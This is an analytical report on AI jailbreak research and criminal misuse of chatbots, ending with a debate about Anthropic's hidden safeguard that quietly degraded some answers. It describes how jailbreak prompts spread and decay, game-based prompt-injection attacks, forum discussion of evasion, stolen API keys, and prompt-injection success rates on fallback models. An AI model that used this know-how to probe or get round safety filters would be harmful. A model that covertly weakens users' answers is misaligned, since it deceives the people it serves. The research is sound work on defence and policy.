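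These people succeeded without understanding how the safeguards worked, so they evidently didn't need that information disclosed. Inie and colleagues also describe a study of 92 people by Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues, in which participants with no training in computing or AI jailbroke models. Those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often.

But the safeguards of 2022 were weak. Trial and error that beat ChatGPT's in an evening may fail against a modern classifier, and a description of the classifier is more useful to an attacker who is stuck.

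### How long a shared jailbreak lasts

In the best-known measurement of jailbreak sharing, *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts.

Nearly four-fifths of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts refined and posted them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

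Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", meaning clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. About nine in ten clusters were small. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in a small cluster, which lasted 42 days, compared with 24 accounts and 208 days for a large one. Shen and colleagues suggest that people passed on prompts that worked and wrote variants of them, while prompts that didn't work soon disappeared.

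These figures measure how long people kept posting a prompt, not how long it kept working. To test that, the researchers tried 55 prompts from the largest clusters on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT. They used questions that OpenAI's policy didn't allow the model to answer.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered with no jailbreak | With a jailbreak, on average | With the most effective jailbreak |
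|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions covered legal and financial advice as well as malware and fraud, and the model often answered the milder ones anyway.

The November version was less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak prompt added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add one and one when the sum came with one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

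That one repair made most of the jailbreaks shared that year useless as posted. Keeping secret how the safeguard worked helped much less, since modified versions of the prompts recovered part of their effect, typically in fewer than ten attempts. The repair also came late, as one of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days.

People shared their test results as well as their prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where users voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed. They could change their votes later, so a visitor could get a fair idea of what still worked without sending any requests. In Swire's terms, good communication among users reduced each visitor's need for learning.

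But anyone at OpenAI could read the votes too. Disclosure is also a problem for jailbreakers, because the more widely they share a prompt, the sooner the company is likely to block it. For this reason, some asked others on Discord not to pass their prompts on to public sites. One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit.

By 2025, a prompt copied from a public site was unlikely to work. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, but only 2.8% of the attacks from Discord succeeded, compared with 2.1% from Reddit and 1.3% from the code-sharing site GitHub. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 68.5% rate from March 2023, because the prompts, models and tests were different, but the gap is very large.

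Ordinary users don't seem to have become more sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that users' attempts grew no more complex over time, while the models' answers became less toxic. Prompts from specialist jailbreaking communities differed little, if at all, in complexity from those on general platforms. But these averages could easily hide a few dozen experts, who may be all that a community needs.

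### When the victim gets a copy

The computer game Tensor Trust provides better evidence on copying. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model how to guard a virtual bank account, and tried to trick other players' models into granting access. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked, so the game fully disclosed the failures of their defenses.

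In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. The study was observational, since nobody randomly assigned attacks to players. To separate the effect of seeing an attack from a general taste for attacking, the researchers compared each attack a player received with others that were circulating among similar players at the time but never reached that player.

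Players used an attack against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases where it had beaten them, 0.7% where it had failed against them, and only 0.03% where they hadn't received it.

Victims also repaired their defences. Many accounts were more or less abandoned, and owners came back within a week after only 27% of breaches. When they returned, they changed their defence in 78% of cases and reused the attack in 45%, often both. The repairs worked fairly well. In the 218 cases with similar attacks before and after the change, the success rate against the repaired account fell from 54% to 24%. The same kinds of attack worked about as well as before against other players.

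Reuse came almost entirely from players who were already attacking. Those who had made 50 or more attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack than a failed one. For those who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. Seeing a working attack gave existing attackers better material but very rarely led defenders to start attacking. Of the 3,244 players who ever attacked, only six began with a text somebody had used on them.

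The game's records also help to answer how much successful attacking comes from invention and how much from copying.

| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| The attacker had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Other players had used it, but the attacker hadn't received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
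| The attacker was the first in the game to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

Texts that attackers had received worked four times as often as new ones. But attackers tried so many new texts that these still produced nearly half of all successes. Some of the "new" texts may have come from websites or research papers outside the game, so the share of successes that attackers invented themselves is probably lower.

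Real money and penalties might change these numbers, and the game used language models from 2023. An AI company's repair also protects every user, rather than a single account as in the game, so copies of the attack become much less useful. Chen and colleagues suggest describing an attack to its victim but withholding the exact text until the repair is in place. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet tested whether victims would repair their defences as well from a description.

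### What criminals tell one another

People who want to commit fraud may learn differently from players of a game. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 threads posted on 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. The threads contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors. In about 40% of the threads, nobody appeared to know more about AI than an ordinary chatbot user, while about a third of the threads showed real expertise.

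Jailbreaking made up 12.8% of the topics that Dupont and colleagues recorded. Forum members posted ready-made prompts, explained general principles and discussed which models were easiest to jailbreak. They thought DeepSeek was permissive and Claude difficult, though these were opinions, not test results. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, also describes forum members asking each other for help with topics ranging from basic access to practical tradecraft. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examines how far forum members put any of this to use.

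Some members posted academic papers on new ways of attacking models and discussed whether these would be useful for crime. This is the most direct evidence that published material reaches the people companies worry about. But the papers describe attacks, which is different from a company publishing its policy or the outline of its filter.

One company announcement did come up, and if it had any effect, it was as a deterrent. When somebody asked for a way to jailbreak Claude, another member replied that this must be hard, because the developers had recently offered $15,000 to $20,000 for one. This is only one post, and a more ambitious reader might have seen the reward as a reason to try.

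Forum members also worried about surveillance. They broadly agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and one advised the others to treat every new chat as if they were sitting in an investigator's office. So the message that companies review conversations and report crimes has reached some of its intended audience. Members mostly responded by taking precautions, such as leaving out identifying details or running a model on their own computer. People who had given up wouldn't be posting advice, though, so a forum can't show how many people gave up.

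Judging from the forums, a banned account also seems cheap to replace. One seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each, which is very little to a fraudster who expects to make thousands.

All of this evidence comes from places where criminals talk to strangers. Dupont and colleagues note that some contributors are probably undercover analysts, and that people with valuable knowledge tend to keep it to themselves. The most capable attackers may use sources that no forum study would find, possibly including company documents.

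### Would withholding documents help?

If evaders mostly learn by trying and copying, withholding documents does little to hinder them. A company would do better to limit how many attempts they get and repair its filter quickly. The evidence for repair is fairly strong, since OpenAI's November 2023 update and the repairs in Tensor Trust both made existing attacks much less effective. The evidence for limiting attempts is more indirect. Limits may do less against people who vote on which prompts work, since they don't each need many attempts, and against people who buy stolen accounts, since they can get more.

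However, jailbreakers may have relied on experiment partly because companies published so little useful information. Anthropic's government testers, who knew far more than the public, found that documents helped them choose where to look. An attacker with the same documents could presumably save time too.

How much that matters depends on how many attempts he gets. Suppose 5 of 100 possible approaches would work, and he never tries the same one twice. A leaked design document lets him rule out 50 of the 95 that would fail. The table gives his chance of finding one that works before the company changes the filter and he has to start again.

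| Attempts before the filter changes | Chance of success without the document | Chance of success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 42% | 69% |
| 50 | 97% | 100% |

The document doubles the attacker's chances if he has three attempts, but it hardly matters if he has 50, because he would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Limiting attempts and repairing quickly therefore make it more valuable to keep such a document secret, because an attacker who can't search for long gains more from knowing where to start.

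Attackers can get around a limit of 10 attempts per person by working together. Five people who divide up the approaches and share what they find have 50 attempts between them, which puts them in the last row of the table. Automated tools also move attackers down the table by letting them make more attempts, unless the company can detect and stop the tools.

The example applies only to documents that narrow the search, such as a detailed design, a list of known weaknesses or a set of thresholds. A policy page that says the filter should block ransomware doesn't rule out any of the 100 approaches, so it wouldn't change the chances in the middle column.

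No published study appears to have isolated the effect of official documents on real attackers. A company could measure it with an experiment on its paid testers. It would give a randomly chosen half everything it has published about a filter and the other half nothing, then count how many requests each group needed to find a serious weakness. Anthropic already counts its testers' requests.

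## Where do misusers go when a filter stops them?

Someone who can't get past a chatbot's filter has other options, and most of them match the kinds of displacement that criminologists found among burglars and robbers.

| What the blocked person does | Type of displacement | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request | Method | Time, and perhaps the account |
| Opens or buys another account | Method | A little money |
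| Switches to another company's model | Place | Often nothing |
| Runs an open-weight model | Place | Hardware, and usually some quality |
| Pays a criminal AI service | Place | A fee, and the risk of a scam |
| Goes back to tools that don't use AI | Method | Whatever the AI would have added |
| Waits for a better unfiltered model | Time | Months of delay |
| Gives up | None | The whole expected gain |

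A company can sometimes spot the first two moves because they happen on its own systems, but it rarely learns about the others. Most of the evidence therefore comes from criminal forums and from companies' reports on the misusers they catch.

### What forum members did

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums. The researchers searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write software from plain instructions). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025.

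A topic model, a program that groups texts by subject, sorted these threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. The researchers then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

About 80% of the threads the language model picked were relevant, but they were misleading because nearly all of them were about coding. Threads chosen at random showed that forum members more often used AI for spam blogs, social media bots and small frauds.

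Members had jailbroken the early chatbots fairly easily. After late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many switched to running open-weight models on their own computers. A downloaded model never changes, so a jailbreak that works on it will keep working. But members found these models slower and much less capable, and running them took a lot of computing power.

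Others didn't need to move. One member spent an hour looking for a script that would download emails from a server and list their subject lines, then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt. A filter has no good reason to block that request, which doesn't reveal whose emails they are. Hughes and colleagues found that experienced coders mostly used AI for ordinary programming like this, much as they had used search engines before.

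Beginners had little use for AI coding tools because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong. The forums already offered them ready-made scripts, often for free. A beginner who fails to get malware out of a chatbot can go back to the scripts he would have used in 2021, so the filter prevents only whatever extra harm the AI would have made possible.

### Criminal chatbots

Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards and often had extra training in crime. The best known was WormGPT. The press and security companies gave these services a lot of attention, and forum members kept asking for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. Members said the chatbots' code needed expert correction, and the conversations they posted discussed crime only in very general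 terms.

One widely reported service soon closed. People who claimed to be its developers wrote in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better. They were complaining about bad publicity, so they had a reason to play the service down, but sceptical forum members had been saying the same thing.

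Customers who left a filtered chatbot for a criminal AI service like this were paying for a worse model. Many of these services also depended on the same few suppliers. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation by Zilong Lin and colleagues of 212 criminal AI services that ran on only eight underlying ones. That is an average of more than 26 services per supplier, so one supplier could have disrupted dozens of sellers by tightening its filters.

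### Is the friction worth having?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that filters are useful even when people can get round them fairly easily, because they add cost and delay. A person who wants one forbidden answer needs a jailbreak to work only once, but a criminal business needs it to keep working.

Suppose a fraudster takes five days to build an automated scheme around a jailbreak and has to start again whenever the company blocks the jailbreak. If each jailbreak lasts 30 days, he can run the scheme for 25 of them. If each lasts a week, he can run it for two days, and if each lasts four days, he never finishes building it. He may lose money even if he finds a new jailbreak every time. The booter takedowns similarly reduced attacks for weeks, even though many of the sites soon came back.

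One objection to this conclusion is that if unfiltered criminal chatbots gave beginners almost no help, filters on ordinary chatbots can't have prevented much harm by beginners. The best reply is that the unfiltered models were weak and the strong ones had filters, so the forums couldn't show what beginners would do with a strong unfiltered model. The study measured what people complained about, which is good evidence that filters got in their way but only indirect evidence that filters reduced crime. The University of Edinburgh's public summary of the research, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, goes a little further than this evidence when it credits safeguards on the major chatbots with "significant effects in reducing harm".

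The forums are also open to anyone, so they reveal little about intelligence services, organised gangs or people who keep a profitable method to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed cybercrime, they would expect forum members to be selling tools and tutorials, as members did after earlier innovations. The researchers found almost no tools or tutorials for running criminal operations with AI. Their argument is persuasive for methods that sell well, but less so for methods that are more profitable to keep secret.

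The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of the newer ones. From January, many forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing, but beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate. The data ended only about a month after Fable 5's release, so the study provides very little evidence of how criminals responded to the model's wider safety margin.

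### Working on somebody else's account

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes people more capable than most of those on the forums. Some had found they could replace an account cheaply by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model at the customer's expense. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

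A stolen API key weakens an AI company's deterrents. If Anthropic closes the account, the thief loses only the effort he put into stealing the key, while the customer may lose a service their business depends on. The thief's activity also appears under the customer's name. A long-standing account with a verified owner normally suggests a trustworthy user, which makes its key more useful to a thief.

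Some misusers look for a stronger model instead of settling for a weaker one. A Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel booking systems stole keys from a company that sells AI services, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed.

Another group sold what it called cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Some customers were probably just looking for a discount, but any who were trying to avoid Anthropic's controls ended up with an unknown model and a compromised account.

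Anthropic concludes from such cases that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks, which seems to contradict the forum study. The two sources differ partly because they chose their material differently. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, while Hughes and colleagues deliberately sampled ordinary conversation. They could both be right if a few people are doing alarming things with AI while thousands of others can't get a script to run.

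*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes a broader analysis by Anthropic of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use, at 67.3% of accounts, was making attack tools such as malware. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, or about 17 per account. This suggests that many of these people accomplished a good deal before they were banned, though several observations may come from a single session.

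These numbers don't measure how many misusers moved elsewhere. The 832 accounts may belong to far fewer people, since someone who loses an account can open another, and Anthropic can't normally see what a banned customer does on a rival's model.

Anthropic also has an interest in looking good in its reports. It published the September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. Reporting that it caught spies and found almost no misuse of its most capable models is useful publicity. Still, Anthropic also disclosed in the report that criminals and suspected state groups used Claude to do serious damage, which a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out.

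### Does caution spread to other tools?

The cameras on some buses also protected buses without cameras, and something similar could happen with AI. People who hear that one company reviews conversations may assume that every company does, and avoid even services that don't.

Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to monitor criminals. But forum members who run a model at home to avoid this can evidently tell which tools are monitored, unlike the bus vandals.

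Distrust of other criminals may spread more easily. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams in 2026, mostly fake offers of access to Claude, and forum members noticed it too. A buyer who can't tell a real stolen account from a fake one may buy neither. Honest companies then benefit from the scammers' bad reputation, much as closing some booters made customers wary of the rest. The study didn't measure whether anyone stopped buying for this reason.

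Companies could test for this kind of spread. If one announced new penalties, the others could check whether misuse also declined on their services, where nothing had changed. They would have to account for the information they already share about misusers, because a decline that follows a shared tip comes from real enforcement on both services rather than a mistaken belief.

### How good is the next tool?

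Even if every misuser moves to another tool, a filter can reduce harm if that tool is less capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some idea of how large the difference in capability can be. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter filters and is open to the public. Anthropic tested the underlying model with its filters off and compared it with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

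| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 245 | 131 |
| Attempts on open-source software that reached the most serious level of attack | 17 | 4 |
| Share of attempts on open-source software that found a flaw | 78.7% | 79.4% |

Someone who has to use Opus 5 instead of Mythos 5.1 is much worse at building exploits, but no worse at finding flaws.

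Suppose a filter blocks 100 people from Mythos 5.1. Forty give up, and 60 switch to an unfiltered tool as good as Opus 5. If each person makes one attempt at the Firefox test, the expected number of working exploits falls from 98 to 31. If each looks for a flaw in open-source software instead, the expected number of successes falls from 79 to 48. That drop comes entirely from the 40 who gave up, because those who switched do just as well as before.

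This makes a filter on writing exploits much more valuable than one on finding vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the source code isn't visible. Anthropic says this is because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Blocking searches of source code would also do little to stop people who could switch to another tool.

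Misusers could still do a lot of damage if filters on the top models pushed them towards weaker ones, which can be quite capable. In the threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates and targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated systems found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month. The group did all this with Claude's less capable models.

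A misuser can also use more than one model. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's filters, and in the four sessions that ended with a working exploit, the testers needed a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Fable added little, since it expects less capable models to do about as well on their own. However, a misuser who gets even harmless help from a strong model may need less from a weaker, unfiltered one.

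The best open-weight models are now some months behind the leading closed ones, so the forum members' low opinion of them may already be out of date. A patient misuser blocked by a filter can wait for an open model to catch up. That delay is valuable if software makers use it to fix the flaws he would have exploited. It is shorter for someone with money, because the largest open models need expensive hardware that a teenager is unlikely to own.

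### A dollar a picture

For fake sexual images of real people, moving misusers to another service may not reduce the harm at all. An image from an obscure paid service can humiliate its victim as badly as one from a famous chatbot. If so, a filter on the chatbot reduces harm only when some people give up instead of switching.

Hughes and colleagues found that such services were on sale by spring 2023. One seller charged $1 for a single picture, $8 for ten, $40 for 50 and $75 for 90.

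In early 2026, Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, began producing sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. According to Hughes and colleagues, Grok's promoters advertised how few restrictions it had on sexual content. The images led to calls to ban X, and in January its owner, Elon Musk, gave in to pressure over them.

With Grok, people with no technical skill produced such pictures on a large scale. The one-dollar price, the search for a seller and the risk of dealing with a criminal had apparently kept many of them from buying one before. This is the best evidence here that a little friction can prevent a lot of harm, although it comes from removing a barrier rather than adding one.

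The comparison is imperfect because Grok also gave people a new reason to make the images. It was part of a social network where they could post the results immediately and see others doing the same. Some users may never have thought of making such images otherwise.

Restricting Grok should have the opposite effect, with casual users giving up and determined ones going back to paid services. How much harm that prevents depends on how many of the pictures each group made. Suppose 1,000 people used Grok this way, and after the restrictions 800 stopped and 200 moved elsewhere. The number of pictures would fall by 80% if everyone had made the same number, but by only 30% if the 200 who moved had made 70% of them. On darknet markets, the people who moved after a closure were more active than those who didn't.

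Counting only the pictures on Grok would miss any move to other services. Researchers could compare searches for rival services before and after the restrictions, as Lang and colleagues did for pornography sites. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what the paid services charge, since a high price is a sign that filters elsewhere are making the images hard to get. Prices also depend on demand and the cost of computing, so a fall in price wouldn't prove that filters had weakened.

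Some misusers go to the trouble of modifying a model themselves. Research at Anglia Ruskin University, which Hughes and colleagues cite, found that communities of child abusers were retraining AI models, partly to remove the restrictions. A chatbot's filter has no effect on what people do with their own models.

### Moving people on purpose

When Fable 5.1 flags a cybersecurity request, most of Anthropic's products send it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This deliberately displaces the blocked person to a weaker tool of the company's choosing. Anthropic reports that the filters triggered consistently in all its tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. It concludes that the new model gives hackers no advantage over the old one.

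The fallback has some clear benefits for Anthropic over a plain refusal. An honest user whose request the filter flagged by mistake still gets an answer. A misuser has less reason to leave for an open-weight model, and while he stays, Anthropic can still review his activity and close his account. Criminologists would call this benign displacement if he would otherwise have gone somewhere worse, but the fallback helps a misuser who would have given up.

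The fallback model is also easier for outsiders to attack. The system card reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in something an AI agent will read, like the landlord's letter in the earlier example. The target can be an honest, unsuspecting user. For these tests, Anthropic left the fallback on but turned off its special protections against prompt injection. Some of the rates below are calculated from Anthropic's published figures.

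| Test | Share handled by a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from public competitions | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, original automated attacker | 95% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 64% | about 89% | 0% |
| Web browsing | 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |

In both coding tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The stronger attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered. In the browsing test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after a fallback, and 20 of those 21 were on Opus 4.8.

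The difference between the models is probably smaller than it looks. The filter determined which requests went to Opus 4.8, so those requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks. The automated coding attackers had trained against earlier Claude models, and the browsing attacks came from tests on Opus 4.7, so both were likely to work better on an older model. There was no real difference between Fable 5.1 and its fallback on attacks from public competitions.

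Even so, the coding results show a harm that a count of blocked misuse would not include. A filter meant to protect the public from hackers can move an honest programmer's work to a model that hackers can hijack more easily. This shifts part of the risk from the hackers' other potential victims to the programmer. Every false positive adds to this risk, and honest security work triggers many.

With Anthropic's protections against prompt injection on, the stronger attacker's overall success rate in the coding test fell from 56.9% to 12.8%. In the browsing test, the strongest protections stopped every attack on Fable 5.1.

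Anthropic also checked how the whole system behaves with the fallback on. The fallback models acted slightly less in line with Anthropic's intentions than Fable 5.1, but were less able to help with anything dangerous. That is a reasonable tradeoff when the person asking is a misuser, but an honest user gets a model that is less capable and easier to hijack, and can take extra care only if she knows about the switch.

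## Should users be told when a filter has acted?

Fable 5 users see a notice when a cybersecurity or biology filter sends their request to a weaker model. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it also included a safeguard that made some answers worse without telling users. Researchers objected, and Anthropic announced within two days that it would make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic had a serious reason for not telling users when its filter had acted. A filter is harder to probe when nobody can see it act, so it can be narrower and interfere with fewer honest people. That argument is partly right, but it leaves out how people behave when they know a hidden filter exists and can't tell whether it has affected them.

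### Two days in June

In its launch post, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). It promised to tell users whenever one caused a fallback.

Anthropic described the hidden safeguard only in the 319-page system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. The safeguard covered work on building frontier AI models, such as writing the software that trains a large model across many machines. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

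Anthropic had therefore disclosed the safeguard in the system card but hidden each use of it, so users could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

The objections began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company soon apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Its account for developers then said that flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal (ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*).

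Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to match. The next day, US export controls took the model off sale, so the visible version was little used before July.

### The argument for hiding a filter

The reasoning that ClaudeDevs gave can be set out in four steps:

1. If users can see when a filter acts, people who want to evade it can probe it.
2. To withstand probing, a visible filter has to block a wider range of requests.
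3. A wider filter blocks more harmless work.
4. A hidden filter is harder to probe, so it can be narrow and make very few mistakes.

Filters are easier to probe when they notify users. thezvi compares the notice to an oracle that tells everyone what does and doesn't trigger the classifier. But hiding the filter only slows probing. If Fable 5 normally solves 80% of some type of task and the hidden safeguard lowers that to 50%, someone who made 40 suspect requests and 40 equally difficult innocent ones would detect the difference about four times in five, whereas a visible notice would reveal the filter after one request.

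Hiding the filter therefore means a prober needs about 80 times as many requests to learn each thing. That would discourage a hobbyist, but not a company with the money to train a frontier model. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, who presumably have the money and skill to run such tests. An honest user who asks a question only once would never find out that the filter had acted.

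At any given moment, a visible filter does have to be wider than a hidden one. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the company had to block 1,485 more harmless requests once attackers learned to lower their scores. But a company can also spend longer improving the classifier. ClaudeDevs acknowledged that visible safeguards take time to get right and that hidden ones had let Anthropic "ship quickly". Anthropic could instead have released the model later or without this safeguard.

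A wider filter affects more harmless requests, but a mistake usually does less harm when the user can see it. A user who sees that her request fell back to Opus 4.8 can decide what to do about it. If she instead gets a deliberately weakened answer without being told, she may spend an afternoon looking for a mistake in her own work.

Thezvi argues that a visible filter that triggered ten times as often would still be less disruptive, because a hidden one makes people suspicious of answers it didn't affect. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for a million requests, 200 of which come from the people the filter is meant to stop. The hidden filter flags 300 requests and the visible one flags 3,000, and each catches all 200. With the hidden filter, users also check 3% of answers for signs of interference, spending two minutes on each.

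| | Hidden and narrow | Visible and ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests affected | 100 | 2,800 |
| Time lost on each | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Total time lost on affected requests | 200 hours | 233 hours |
| Time spent checking other answers | 1,000 hours | 0 |

Without the last row, the two filters harm honest users about equally, and Anthropic's choice looks reasonable. Counting suspicion makes the hidden filter five times as harmful. The real amount of suspicion is unknown, but it wasn't zero, since Thezvi saw many people on Twitter confidently claim that the true rate must be far above 0.03%.

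Users were suspicious only because Anthropic had told them about the policy. A company could avoid that suspicion by hiding the policy as well, but this would be worse, because someone would probably discover the filter eventually and users would then wonder what else the company had hidden. Anthropic deserves some credit for describing the safeguard, even on an obscure page.

People outside the company can't easily check the last step, that a hidden filter can be narrow and accurate. The 0.03% figure is an estimate of the share of requests the safeguard would affect, and doesn't show how many of those would be harmless. Users also can't report mistakes they don't see, so the company loses a source of corrections.

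Hiding a filter could reduce displacement, an advantage that ClaudeDevs didn't mention. If the fallback is visible, a rival laboratory can see straight away that it should use another tool. If it is hidden, the laboratory's engineers might keep working with poor answers for weeks. But the same would happen to any honest engineer whom the filter flagged by mistake.

### What the critics feared

Jonathon Ready, a developer who runs a small travel website, trained some of its AI components himself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), he wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about those components, he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic had given examples of frontier development but no clear boundary, and ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did five years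 ago.

Researchers faced a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 5 a thousand machine-learning tasks, and a hidden safeguard lowers its success rate on 100 of them from 80% to 50%. Its overall score falls from 80% to 77%, and she reports 77% as the model's ability. If a rival model scores 78%, she wrongly ranks it above Fable 5. If the safeguard instead visibly falls back to Opus 4.8, she can separate that model's answers from Fable 5's. One user replied to ClaudeDevs that nobody could have known whether test results were comparable while the intervention was silent.

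People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about. ClaudeDevs invited users to report mistaken flags through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, but users can only do this if they notice that a filter has acted.

Others thought the safeguard was dishonest. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* quotes a Reddit user who considered a refusal "fair enough" but described the hidden safeguard as taking customers' money and poisoning their code. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for its other restrictions. After Anthropic adopted one, he praised the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust.

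These critics were describing a risk rather than an actual corrupted result, and Anthropic expected little effect on other work. But Anthropic's own tests make their worry understandable. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, along with what Anthropic called apparent distress. The launched version didn't increase those signs of distress. Still, a user who encountered a reasoning failure could easily have mistaken it for an ordinary error.

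Thezvi agrees that the hidden safeguard was a bad mistake but points out that every AI company restricts its models in ways users can't see. Training makes a model avoid certain subjects, and users don't see a notice each time it does.

Training affects the model for everyone, so outsiders can test it and publish what they find. But a safeguard that acts only on certain requests can weaken one customer's answers without changing the results of public tests. When Anthropic suspects spam or malware, it adds unseen instructions, which raises the same problem for anyone it suspects by mistake.

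### A safeguard that also helped Anthropic

Anthropic justified the safeguard on safety grounds, because it worried that Claude would help other developers build dangerous systems without comparable protections, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also had a commercial interest in slowing those developers down. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the company called the measures "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the revised system card. Goldman notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

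Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Thezvi thinks Anthropic had both motives and considers both legitimate.

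The commercial motive makes notice more important. Anthropic has a reason to fix a biology filter that blocks too much, because the mistakes disappoint its own customers. But it may benefit when a filter on rival developers blocks too much. Customers who can see and report those mistakes put some pressure on Anthropic to fix them.

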